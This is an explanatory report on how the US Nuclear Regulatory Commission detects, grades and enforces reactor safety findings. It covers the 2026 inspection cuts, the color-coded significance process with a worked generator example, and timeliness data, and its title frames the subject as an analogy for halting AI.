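# How long the US nuclear regulator takes to turn an inspector's finding into enforcement, and what that implies for halting AI

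## What is the Reactor Oversight Process, and who watches a plant?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. A company, called the licensee, needs an NRC operating license to run a power reactor in the United States. The licensee must follow the plant's approved design, federal regulations and technical specifications, which set operating limits and the time allowed to restore them or shut the reactor down. The licensee remains responsible for safety, and the NRC checks samples of its work.

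Most of these rules exist to prevent core damage. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so water has to keep flowing through the core even when the plant is shut down. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding breaks open and the fuel may melt, which releases radioactive material into the cooling system. That system and the containment building around it are then the remaining barriers between the material and the public. Such accidents are too rare for a count to give a reliable rate, so the NRC uses an estimate called the core damage frequency (CDF), which is the yearly probability that a given reactor's core is damaged. It judges many faults by how much they increase the CDF.

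Since April 2000 the NRC has overseen operating plants through the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which combines inspection, performance data, assessment and enforcement. When inspectors establish that a licensee has fallen short in more than a minor way, the NRC records a finding and rates its seriousness by color, from Green (the least serious) through White and Yellow to Red. The color determines how much further attention the plant receives.

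### Why the ROP replaced the earlier system

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began to review each plant's overall performance every 12 to 24 months, in a program called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. In the late 1980s it added meetings of senior managers, who could put a plant on a "Watch List". According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2024), a listed plant usually faced a meeting with the agency's commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million in dollars of the time. But many people found the listing decisions subjective and hard to predict, and the heads of the NRC's regional offices could overrule them.

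By the late 1990s the public, the industry and Congress were complaining that NRC decisions lacked objectivity and came at unpredictable times, and that different regions treated similar problems differently. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed sorting performance into bands separated by measurable thresholds. NRC staff drew on that idea for their own plan in January 1999, tried it for six months at two sites in each of the four regions, and extended it to every operating plant on 2 April 2000. The new system made the agency's response much easier to predict, but the ordinary response now depended on a graded result, which takes time to produce.

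### What the NRC measures

The ROP divides plant safety into seven "cornerstones". *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) sets them out in three groups. Four concern the reactor: initiating events (preventing upsets that would challenge the safety systems), mitigating systems (the equipment that responds to an accident), barrier integrity (cladding, cooling system and containment) and emergency preparedness. Two concern radiation, one for workers and one for the public. The last is physical protection against sabotage and intrusion.

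Evidence on each cornerstone comes from inspections and from performance indicators, figures that the licensee compiles and reports to the NRC, such as the number of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns). An indicator that crosses a threshold counts against the plant much as a colored finding does. This has become uncommon. The average number of indicators worse than Green per year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and every one in the later period involved an upset in plant operation that had already happened. Such indicators are poor at revealing faults in equipment that the plant has not yet needed to use. The NRC depends on its inspectors and the licensee's staff to find those faults.

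### Resident inspectors and visiting teams

A resident inspector is an NRC employee stationed full time at a plant. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a site with one or two reactors has two residents, and a site with three reactors has three. A resident or qualified substitute should be there every working day, and any gap in qualified coverage should last no more than three working days. Each resident office also ensures that inspectors spend at least 50 hours a year at the site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the plant cannot easily predict. Residents may stay at one site for at most ten years, and they spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else, which helps them stay independent.

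Resident inspectors walk the plant, watch the control room, observe tests and follow maintenance. Specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect subjects that need more depth, including engineering design, radiation protection, security and emergency planning. Until 2026, the largest of these visits was an engineering inspection by a team of six, budgeted at 490 hours. The same four-year cycle also included three narrower engineering inspections of 210 hours each. Together, the residents and specialists see a small part of what goes on at a plant. They choose their samples by risk and can miss faults outside them.

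The NRC has had difficulty keeping its resident inspector posts filled. It had 116 of these posts in 2023, and its *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* puts staffing at 92.0%, against a target of 95%. Sixteen sites fell below 90%. Region IV had the lowest staffing, at 85.0%, and 15 of its 26 resident positions lost or gained an inspector within the year. At Arkansas Nuclear One, where staffing was 68.5%, the NRC advertised the senior post four times, twice with a 50% relocation incentive, and drew almost no applicants.

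These percentages also overstate how often an inspector is on site. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023) defines staffing by the days on which a qualified inspector holds the assignment. A permanent resident who is away on leave, in training or on other duties still counts as present unless the absence lasts more than six weeks. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported seven resident offices below 90% staffing, an improvement on previous years. However, the NRC missed its standard for completing the year's baseline inspections because of that autumn's government shutdown.

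### What happens on the day a concern arises

Suppose a resident inspector sees oil under a backup pump. If the oil might affect safety and deserves a closer look, the observation becomes an "issue of concern", a term the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines. The inspector raises it with plant staff and keeps the branch chief, a supervisor in the regional office, informed of any question that will be hard to settle. Plant staff enter the problem in the licensee's corrective action program, where the plant logs and ranks its own problems, looks for causes and tracks repairs.

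The licensee has to deal with the pump while the NRC decides on enforcement, so a slow decision does not mean that the pump stays broken. If the technical specifications require the pump, the time limit for restoring it applies whatever the NRC later concludes. The NRC has to decide whether the licensee failed to do something it should have done, and how much that failure mattered. If inspectors lack the facts to decide, they may carry the question forward as an "unresolved item".

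At this stage, inspectors pass minor problems to the licensee and do not track them individually, though the licensee must still correct every violation. The NRC therefore relies heavily on the licensee's corrective action program working properly, and its *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) requires inspectors to establish, among other things, whether the licensee can find, rank and fix its own problems.

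### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

The baseline inspection program is the minimum that every plant receives, however well it performs. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to it since the ROP began. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, had put the staff's plan to them in February with these figures, in hours per site per year:

| Inspection area | Before | Proposed | Change |
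|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Indicator review, corrective action, event follow-up | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the 38% includes savings the NRC had already made in 2025 and a separate proposal on security. The figure does not reflect two changes the commissioners made to the plan. They moved the new 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, which saves roughly another 117 hours a year (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had also wanted to drop a team inspection of the corrective action program, but the commissioners kept a smaller version every three years. The NRC's *Problem Identification and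 Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) budgets 64 to 81 hours for each of those visits, or about 24 hours a year. If the rest of the plan holds, the two changes bring the total to about 1,150 hours and the cut to about 43%.

Congress, in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the president, in a May 2025 executive order, had told the NRC to reduce the burden of oversight. The agency argues that plants have become safer while inspection hours have barely changed. King reports that the yearly number of accident sequence precursors, which are events or equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, is now about 60% lower than in 2000. Scrams since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the ROP's first five years, with a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the years before. Ten years of inspection work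 on corrective action programs had produced 972 findings. Twelve were White, and none of those came from the team inspections.

The drawback is that the NRC could see problems later. The staff acknowledged that with less inspection, early signs of declining safety could take longer to notice, and that without large teams, some hidden design faults could be missed altogether. Two commissioners who voted for most of the plan raised the same concern. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, warned that the combined changes "may turn a proactive process into a reactive one". Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, noted that because the NRC was also raising the threshold for treating a problem as more than minor, some problems that used to appear in public inspection reports would now appear only in the licensee's records. He recalled that inquiries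 into Three Mile Island had faulted the NRC for attending to new licenses at the expense of plants already running. Both commissioners wanted the engineering inspection to stay annual, at least until the NRC had reviewed how the new version worked, but they were outvoted.

Crowell also disputed the claim that inspection effort had stayed level. Baseline hours rose after 2000 and peaked near 2,400 per site in 2007–2012, so the approved program is about half its peak size.

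The staff's trends are convincing evidence that plants have fewer serious events, but they provide little evidence about how quickly anyone finds a fault. Part of the fall in findings worse than Green came from revised security thresholds, and much of the rest came from plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. Neither change means that faults were found sooner. The improvement also took place under some 2,000 or more hours of inspection a year, so it cannot show what happens at 1,200. The count of White findings is also a weak argument against the team visits, because the visits are meant to judge whether a licensee's whole system for catching problems works. Marzano made a similar case for engineering inspections, which look for equipment that is close to failing and so mostly yield Green findings. He named the kinds of weakness that recent inspections had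 uncovered, such as poor preventive maintenance and gaps in design control, but gave no numbers.

The cut seems likely to lengthen the time some design faults stay hidden, but nobody can yet say by how much. The new program took effect on 1 July 2026, and the staff aim to finish assessing it in December 2028. A larger share of faults found only when equipment fails would be one sign that faults are staying hidden longer, but the new screening rules favor findings with an actual effect on the plant and would raise that share anyway.

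### What counts as the lag

The time between a fault and its enforcement has three parts, with different causes. Let *t₀* be the day the fault begins, *t₁* the identification date (the day from which the NRC counts), *t₂* the day the NRC issues a final color, and *t₃* the day of the penalty, the order or the closure of the matter. Then:

- hidden time = *t₁* − *t₀*, while the fault exists and nobody has recognized it;
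- grading time = *t₂* − *t₁*, while the NRC decides how serious it was;
- response time = *t₃* − *t₂*, while the consequences follow.

The total lag is *t₃* − *t₀*. A case can have more than one *t₃*, since the NRC may impose a penalty long before it closes the matter. The cut in inspection hours mainly affects hidden time. The NRC's 255-day timeliness goal covers only grading time.

The NRC does not track hidden time. Its closest measure is "exposure time", which the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) defines as the period when the affected equipment could not do the job that the plant's risk model assumes. The two can differ a good deal, since a badly designed part may sit in a plant for years and still work, which adds to hidden time but not to exposure time. Repair time after discovery counts only toward exposure time.

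The NRC defines the identification date as the day the agency brought the issue to the licensee's attention, the day the failure revealed itself, or the day the licensee documented the resulting condition in its corrective action program. This definition dates from June 2023, and the NRC still listed that version in its 2026 manual index.

In a hypothetical case, a crew fits the wrong seal to a backup pump on 1 March. If an inspector notices the part number in the work records on 10 June and tells the plant's managers, the identification date is 10 June and the hidden time is 101 days. If nobody notices until the pump fails a test on 2 August, the identification date is 2 August and the hidden time is 154 days. If a plant engineer spots the leaking seal on 20 April and logs it, the identification date is 20 April and the hidden time is 50 days, even if no NRC inspector reads the entry until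 June. In that last case, the NRC's clock starts weeks before the NRC knows there is a problem to grade.

The events can also overlap. The engineer may log the leak in April but dismiss it as trivial, and an inspector may show in June that it was not. The NRC classes the problem as identified by its own inspectors, because the licensee misjudged it. Both April and June fit the definition of the identification date, which doesn't set which takes priority, and the choice changes the official grading time by almost two months.

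The NRC applies the 255-day measure only to findings that it has told the licensee may be worse than Green, which are a small minority of all findings. It also leaves out any period in which a regulatory reason outside the ROP held up the work, so a case can take more calendar days than the NRC counts. The NRC's yearly report should disclose any such pause and its length.

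## How does an observation become a color-coded finding?

The NRC grades what its inspectors find through the significance determination process (SDP), a series of decisions that can end at almost any step. Inspectors make the early decisions under supervision, and most problems are rated minor or Green and go no further. Managers, risk analysts and a four-member panel take over when a problem might be White, Yellow or Red, which the NRC calls "greater-than-Green". The main current rules took effect on 18 May 2026.

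An invented case illustrates the steps. A plant has a backup diesel generator to power its cooling pumps if outside power fails. The generator fails to start in a test, 60 days after its last successful run. Mechanics find a worn-out relay that was due for replacement two years earlier under the licensee's own maintenance schedule. They replace it, and two days later the generator works again.

### Performance deficiency

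The inspector first decides whether the problem is a performance deficiency. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), it is one if it resulted from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or a standard it had adopted for itself, and if the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. The overdue relay meets both conditions.

The deficiency in this case is the missed replacement, which caused the generator to fail. The SDP estimates how much risk that failure added. If the relay had failed early because of a hidden manufacturing flaw, the plant would have run the same risk, but the NRC would have found no performance deficiency and assigned no color. The agency would have had to address the flaw in another way, such as a new regulation or a required change to the plant. A color therefore measures only the risk added by poor performance, so a plant without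 one may still have been at risk.

Inspectors do not need to fully investigate causes at this point, because the NRC accepts their reasonable judgment. This lets them move on quickly, but the licensee can later dispute what the deficiency was. Some violations also follow a separate route to enforcement, notably deliberate ones and those that caused actual harm or hindered the NRC's work.

### Dropping unclear issues

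Inspectors sometimes cannot tell whether the licensee broke a rule. For example, a license written decades ago may not make clear whether a certain valve has to survive an earthquake. Specialists could spend weeks searching old documents to settle the question, even though the problem would rate Green at worst.

The NRC has a procedure for abandoning such questions, called Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution. Inspectors may use it when all of the following hold:

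- they have considered the licensee's information and still cannot conclude that it broke a requirement or missed its own standard;
- the issue could not be worse than Green, or the equivalent level in the separate enforcement route, even if they confirmed it;
- settling it would take more effort than it is worth, or would probably miss the NRC's time limits for minor matters.

They may also drop an issue if headquarters specialists, after a formal request for technical help, recommend no further action on the same grounds. After the inspection ends, the lead inspector's branch chief and division managers review every open issue each week and decide whether to continue. They must also consider dropping an issue once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours on it. Inspectors can recommend stopping before either point. The procedure does not cover cases where the requirement is clear to the NRC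 and the licensee simply disagrees.

This is a sensible way to avoid long arguments over small matters, but it requires the NRC to judge how serious an issue could be before establishing exactly what the issue is. The safest method is a bounding analysis, in which a risk analyst assumes the worst plausible version of the problem and checks that it would still be Green. The NRC also accepts the inspector's answers to standard screening questions, which are quicker but more likely to miss an unusual combination of faults. Dropping an issue also leaves the requirement unclear, so the same question can come up at the next inspection unless the NRC clarifies the rule separately.

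### Minor or Green

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. Using the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026), the inspector matches the problem to one of the seven cornerstones of safety. The failed generator belongs under mitigating systems. If a problem touches several cornerstones, the inspector and managers choose one. The cornerstone determines which questions come next, and the answers determine whether the problem is minor, Green, or in need of further evaluation.

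This is the part of the process that the NRC changed most in May 2026. Until then, inspectors decided whether a problem was minor in a separate step, using general questions and a catalogue of past cases. The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023) described minor problems as failures with insignificant effects on safety or regulation, which left a good deal to judgment. The agency has abolished the catalogue and moved the decision into the SDP's questions. It has also raised the threshold, so a problem generally has to have had some actual impact to count as more than minor.

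King set out what this means for each cornerstone. A problem that might upset the reactor must have actually done so, for instance by causing a scram. For safety equipment and barriers, the equipment must have been inoperable or unavailable, or an error in design or calculation must have removed the reason to presume it would work. Radiation problems qualify if, for example, the licensee exceeded a regulatory limit or lost control of someone's exposure. A weakness in emergency planning must affect the most important functions in an accident, and a security weakness must hamper the response to an attack or seriously compromise control over who enters the plant.

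The problem would be more than minor under this test because the generator could not start. If an inspector had noticed the overdue relay a year earlier, while the generator still ran, the plant would have lost only some safety margin. That problem would now normally count as minor and stay out of the public inspection report.

The staff's main argument for the change was consistency. The number of Green findings used to vary widely between the NRC's regions, and the gap was largest in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed it, but the training was given only once, and its effect faded as inspectors left. The problem continued to appear in surveys and reviews between 2015 and 2023. The staff also looked at five other federal agencies, including those for aviation and workplace safety, and concluded that all of them concentrated formal enforcement on serious, willful or repeated violations.

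The evidence of inconsistency is good, but it is a stronger reason to clarify the questions than to raise the threshold. The NRC could have tried to write more objective criteria and still recorded problems that threatened future reliability. King's paper acknowledges that fewer Green findings could reduce public confidence and affect the search for "cross-cutting issues", weaknesses such as poor procedures that appear in several findings. It also records a formal internal objection to the new test and marks the signatory for Region III as not concurring. The objection itself is not public.

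In the May revision, NRC staff changed only the boundary between minor and Green, and left the grading of more serious problems alone. Under the new questions, inspectors consider whether a problem could be risk-significant before they consider whether it is minor. If they apply the questions properly, they should not class a fault serious enough to be White as minor.

Radiation findings are an exception, because the NRC changed their higher grades separately in August 2026. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed two grounds for grading a worker-radiation finding above Green: a compromised ability to assess workers' doses, and a substantial potential for overexposure. Both are now only signs that a deficiency is more than minor. Days later, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) revised the grading of findings about radioactive releases and about public exposure from transporting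 radioactive material.

### What the colors mean

For most reactor deficiencies, the color depends on ΔCDF, the resulting increase in core damage frequency. The NRC also uses the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly probability of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The thresholds for ΔLERF are ten times lower, because such a release does much more harm than core damage that stays inside the containment building.

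| Color | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year | The NRC's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | up to 10⁻⁷ | Very low significance; safety objectives fully met |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ | Low significance; minimal reduction in safety margin |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Moderate significance; significant reduction in safety margin |
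| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | above 10⁻⁵ | High significance; possibly an unacceptable loss of safety margin |

A ΔCDF of 10⁻⁶ is one extra chance in a million per year of damaging the core, and the Red threshold is one in ten thousand. An increase in the risk of either core damage or a large early release can put a finding in a higher band. A faulty containment valve might leave the chance of core damage unchanged but raise the chance of a large early release by 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which would make the finding White. Even a Red finding does not necessarily mean the public was in undue danger, since enough safety margin may have remained.

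The White and Yellow bands each span a tenfold range of risk, while Green has no lower limit and Red has no upper limit. Two White findings can therefore differ almost tenfold in risk, and a White finding can carry nearly the same risk as a Yellow one.

The NRC often has no risk number for findings on security, emergency planning and radiation. A plant's risk model calculates how equipment failures and operator errors could lead to core damage, so it can't account for a badly run evacuation drill or a worker's radiation dose. For these subjects, the NRC often uses flowcharts and written criteria, which it calls "deterministic" methods. Its qualitative analysis for emergency planning considers, among other things, whether the licensee failed to correct a known weakness. Physical security has its own procedure. For computer security, the NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process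 for Power Reactors* (2026) uses a diagram to determine whether a problem is more than minor.

A flowchart usually gives a faster and more predictable answer than a risk calculation. But its result depends heavily on the thresholds the agency chose, and the August changes to the radiation rules show that the NRC can lower the ratings of a whole class of findings by editing the criteria. Faults during a shutdown have a separate procedure, which still ends in a risk estimate if the first screening is inconclusive. If none of the standard tools suits a case, the NRC can use qualitative criteria, normally with senior managers' approval.

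### The Inspection Finding Review Board

When a finding does not screen as Green, the regional office usually convenes an Inspection Finding Review Board. The NRC began trialing these boards in 2016 to make decisions on more serious findings more efficient, and extended them to every cornerstone in 2018. Under the NRC's *Inspection Finding Review Board* (2024), which the agency reissued in April 2026, a senior regional manager chairs the board. The other members are the lead inspector, a risk specialist called a senior reactor analyst, the branch chiefs responsible for the inspection and the plant, and an enforcement specialist.

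The board agrees on the exact wording of the performance deficiency, how the deficiency caused the fault, and who will do each part of the risk estimate and by when. It does not choose a color. In the generator case, the members would have to agree that the missed replacement caused the failure, rather than, for example, a faulty repair last year. The chair then phones the plant's senior managers to explain the outcome and ask for any information the NRC needs. From then on, the chair is the single point of contact for the licensee's management.

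When to hold the board meeting is a matter of judgment. An early meeting gets the work started, but the facts may still be uncertain, and a later change to the deficiency can mean redoing the risk analysis. Waiting for better facts uses up time before the analysis begins. The region can skip the board if experience shows that a simple calculation will produce a Green result, or if a flowchart gives an exceptionally clear answer.

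### Estimating the risk

The senior reactor analyst then evaluates the risk in detail with a computer model of the plant. The model works through combinations of events that lead to core damage, such as a storm that cuts off outside power followed by the failure of both backup generators. The analyst runs the model once with the generator working and once with it failed, and the difference between the results is the rate at which the fault added risk.

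The result depends on whether the analyst judges that operators could have repaired the generator before the core overheated or used the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for emergencies. It also depends on how likely the analyst thinks fires, floods and earthquakes were to make the failure matter. The NRC has a handbook of standard methods, but it acknowledges in its rules that findings vary too much for the handbook to settle everything and that analysts need "a certain degree of skill of the craft". A second qualified analyst reviews the work, checking the main assumptions and whether the NRC treated similar cases the same way.

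The analyst also needs the exposure time, the period when the equipment could not do its job. If the date of failure is known, the NRC counts the whole period from that date. If it is unknown, the NRC counts half the time between the last proof that the equipment worked and the discovery of the fault, which is the average if the failure was equally likely on any day in between. The NRC also counts in full any repair time during which the equipment was out of action.

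For the generator, suppose the model shows that the fault added risk at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year for as long as it lasted. The increase for the finding is that rate multiplied by the exposure time as a fraction of a year:

ΔCDF = (1.2 × 10⁻⁴) × (days of exposure ÷ 365)

The generator last worked 60 days before the failed test, and nobody knows when the relay failed, so the NRC counts half that time, 30 days. This gives 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the White band. But the two days of repair bring the exposure time to 32 days and the result to 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow.

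Small changes in the facts or assumptions can move the finding back again:

| Assumption | Days counted | ΔCDF per year | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure date unknown, before adding repair | 30 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| Failure date unknown, with two days of repair | 32 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Relay known to have failed just after the last run, with repair | 62 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| A record shows the generator working 56 days before discovery, with repair | 30 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
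| Added risk rate 10% lower, with two days of repair | 32 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | White |

A test record from four days later would be enough for the licensee to avoid a Yellow finding. So would persuading the NRC that operators could have restarted the generator in one emergency out of ten, provided that a restart would have prevented core damage in those cases. Even a 5% reduction in the risk rate would be enough. No model of a whole nuclear plant is accurate to within 5%, so when a finding is this close to a threshold, its color depends as much on the choice of assumptions as on the fault.

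Licensees therefore have good reason to hire their own analysts and dispute details that look trivial, since a Yellow finding brings considerably more NRC oversight than a White one. The NRC has reason to take their arguments seriously, because licensees know their equipment better than anyone and some of the arguments will be right. But a licensee will look hard for evidence that lowers the estimate and has little reason to look for evidence that raises it, so the NRC's own analysts and the second reviewer have to correct for that bias.

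### The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel

A Significance and Enforcement Review Panel must approve any White, Yellow or Red finding before the NRC can issue it. Under the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the panel has four voting members. One is the sponsor, the manager responsible for the case, who is usually from the regional office and is normally the person who chaired the review board. The other three come from headquarters, one each from the division that runs the ROP, the technical office for the subject, and the Office of Enforcement. All four vote on both the color and the proposed enforcement action.

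The three headquarters votes are an important check on the sponsor, who has steered the case from the start and could have grown attached to a particular answer. The panel aims for consensus, which means that every member broadly accepts the result, though the decision need not be unanimous. The director of the ROP division, or a deputy, decides whether the panel has reached consensus. If it hasn't, the members write one-page statements of their positions and meet again. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to their deputy directors, and from there to the heads of the offices involved.

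A panel can meet at three points. It holds a planning meeting if the case needs unusual expertise, relies on qualitative criteria or is waiting for a criminal investigation. It must approve any preliminary color above Green. It meets again for the final decision if the NRC staff propose to change the preliminary result. For a straightforward White finding, the members can approve the preliminary color by email if they all agree, but a Yellow or Red finding needs a meeting. In the generator case, the two days of repair would therefore affect the procedure as well as the color.

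When missing facts could move a finding across several color thresholds, the panel labels it "greater-than-Green" and tells the licensee what information would settle the color. The NRC can then publish a preliminary result before the color is certain. If the panel instead concludes that the finding is Green, that decision is final.

An inspection report is often due before the panel has decided. In that case, the report describes the finding and lists its significance as "to be determined". Inspectors are not allowed to keep the finding open as an unresolved item while they work out how serious it was.

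### The licensee's reply

After the panel makes a preliminary decision, the NRC sends the licensee a letter with the proposed color and the reasoning behind it, in enough detail for the licensee to challenge the decision. The licensee can reply in writing, ask for a meeting called a regulatory conference, or accept the result.

The May 2026 rules added a shortcut for uncontested findings. If the NRC needs no further information, the sponsor can phone the licensee before anyone drafts the preliminary letter and ask whether it wants to contest the finding. If the licensee does not, the NRC can go straight to the final letter. This "choice call" did not appear in the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2025). It should save time when the two sides agree, but those cases were already easier, and it does not speed up a contested case like the generator's.

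Until the preliminary result is public, NRC and licensee analysts often talk informally about the risk estimate. After that, new evidence must go through formal correspondence or the conference, and most of it becomes public. At the conference, NRC staff explain how they reached the preliminary color, and the licensee says where it disagrees. In the generator case, the licensee might bring the missing test record or a calculation of how quickly operators could have replaced the relay. Before the conference ends, the NRC staff meet privately to decide whether they need more information. They do not announce a decision at the conference.

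The public can watch and record an open conference but cannot take part, although NRC staff answer their questions afterwards. Conferences on security findings are closed.

The staff then consider whether the new information should change the result. They use the "best available information", the NRC's term for evidence that is ready to use when they make the decision. A licensee cannot delay the case indefinitely by promising another study. If it does not provide what the NRC needs within a reasonable time, the panel decides on the evidence it has.

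This rule limits delay but can make findings less accurate, since a late study may sometimes be correct. The NRC has accepted this because a color is supposed to inform decisions about current oversight and is much less useful if it arrives years late.

### The final letter and appeals

The NRC announces the final color in a letter, which also covers any related violation. If the licensee contested the finding at a conference, the NRC must justify in the letter any decision not to adopt the licensee's views. Headquarters must agree to every letter for a Yellow or Red finding. For a White finding, the panel decides case by case whether headquarters must agree. The commissioners receive notice before a letter with a formal violation goes out, but they do not vote on the color.

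A licensee that still disagrees can appeal a final White, Yellow or Red result. Under the NRC's appeal procedure (2024), staff should not let an appeal become a long review that takes up extensive resources. That version of the procedure was still current in the August *Table of Contents* (2026) for the NRC's inspection manual. An accepted appeal can include a public meeting, as the agency clarified in *Change Notice 21-006* (2021).

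A licensee that declines both a written reply and a conference gives up its right to appeal the final color, so it cannot save its best arguments for the appeal. If the generator's owner accepted a Yellow finding over the telephone and discovered the missing test record a month later, it could not appeal.

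## How long does it take to settle a color?

For a finding that may be greater-than-Green, the NRC aims to issue a final color within 255 days of the identification date, or about 36 weeks. Its staff divide the time into three stages:

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Identification date to exit meeting | 120 | 120 |
| Exit meeting to preliminary letter or inspection report | 45 | 165 |
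| Preliminary letter or report to final letter | 90 | 255 |

At the exit meeting, inspectors present their results to the plant's managers. By then they should have identified the performance deficiency, so the first 120 days include most of the fact-finding. The last 90 days cover the licensee's reply, any regulatory conference and the final decision. The NRC counts only the 255-day total in its yearly self-assessment. The earlier dates are interim goals, and a case that falls behind at the start can still finish on time.

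Suppose the backup generator in the invented case failed its test on 1 March and mechanics had it running again by 3 March. If the NRC used all the time allowed, it would hold the exit meeting on 29 June, send the preliminary letter on 13 August, and send the final letter on 11 November. By then the generator would have been back in service for more than eight months. The time limit is a target for NRC staff, and a finding that takes longer is still valid.

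### The earlier 90-day measure

The NRC used to measure only the last stage. Its staff aimed to issue a final color within 90 days of the letter or report that first described the possible finding to the licensee. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, which runs to December 2018, gave Congress the percentage of cases that met this target in each of the past ten years.

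The 90-day measure did not count time before the first letter. If inspectors spent 300 days deciding what the licensee had done wrong, and the NRC then took 80 days to reach a final color, the case counted as on time after 380 days. A case that took only 160 days counted as late if 100 of them came after the letter. Staff could therefore meet the target by holding back the letter until they were nearly sure of the answer.

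The NRC changed the limit to 255 days in 2020. It reissued its main SDP rules that November, but applied the longer limit to every finding it settled that year. The NRC appendix that defines its self-assessment measures had already taken effect on 1 June. Results under the old and new measures are not comparable, because the new one includes months of work that the old one left out.

### Results since 2020

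The NRC settled four potentially greater-than-Green findings in 2020. Three were late, one each at Browns Ferry in Alabama, Vogtle in Georgia and Clinton in Illinois, according to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*. The 2021 edition lists two late cases out of three, at Point Beach in Wisconsin and FitzPatrick in New York.

All three late findings in the NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* were at one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. The late cases in the calendar year 2023 edition were at Browns Ferry again, Columbia in Washington State and V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

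The NRC rates its own timeliness with the same color names it uses to rate plants. Under its current criteria, Green means at most one finding was late, Yellow means two or three were, and Red means four or more were.

| Year | Findings settled | Late | Share late | NRC's rating of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 3 | 75% | Yellow |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 67% | Yellow |
| 2022 | 9 | 3 | 33% | Yellow |
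| 2023 | 17 | 3 | 18% | Yellow |
| 2024 | – | 0 or 1 | – | Green |
| 2025 | – | 0 or 1 | – | Green |

From 2021 to 2023, the NRC was late on 8 of 29 findings, or 28%. Including 2020, it was late on 11 of 33. The number of late findings hardly changed over those four years, but the total grew, so the share that were late fell steeply.

The entries for 2024 and 2025 are inferred from the ratings. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2024* (Aird, 2025) reports that all 17 of the NRC's measures were Green except resident inspector staffing. For 2025, Aird names the five measures that fell short, and timeliness is not one of them. Both summaries omit the number of cases, so they do not show what share was late.

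The ratings have two weaknesses. They depend on the number of late findings rather than the share that were late, so a year with one finding, settled late, would be Green. They also count a late finding only in the year the NRC settles it, so an unsettled case does not affect the rating, however long it has been open.

The NRC reported that by 15 February 2022, four findings had passed 255 days and it had settled only one of them. It warned that four late findings would turn its rating Red. But it settled only three late findings during 2022, so at least one of the four must have stayed open past the end of the year, and the rating stayed Yellow.

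The Columbia finding is the most likely candidate. The NRC numbers its enforcement cases by the year it opens them, and this case has a 2021 number. The final letter is dated 1 June 2023, according to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations*, so the case took at least 517 days. If it was also one of the four that had passed the limit by February 2022, it took at least 726 days, or about two years.

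The yearly reports record whether each finding met the time limit, but not how many days it took. Readers therefore cannot use them to calculate a median or to tell a case that was a week late from one that was a year late. The Columbia dates show that a late case can take at least twice the time allowed.

Ordinary findings are settled much faster. A Green finding is normally final when it appears in an inspection report, and the NRC has deadlines for issuing those reports. Of the 2,065 reports it issued from 2020 to 2023, only 26 were late. More than 20 were late in 2025 alone, when the autumn government shutdown disrupted this work. Most findings are Green. The NRC issued 443 Green findings from its 2023 inspections, against 14 that it finalized as White, Yellow or Red that year. The long delays affect few cases, but those are the ones the agency considers most serious.

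### The 2022 timeliness review

After missing its target in 2020 and 2021, the NRC examined why cases ran late. The best-known figure from that review is that 11 of 17 findings (65%) took more than 255 days. This is more than twice the 28% for 2021–2023, mainly because the two figures cover different cases.

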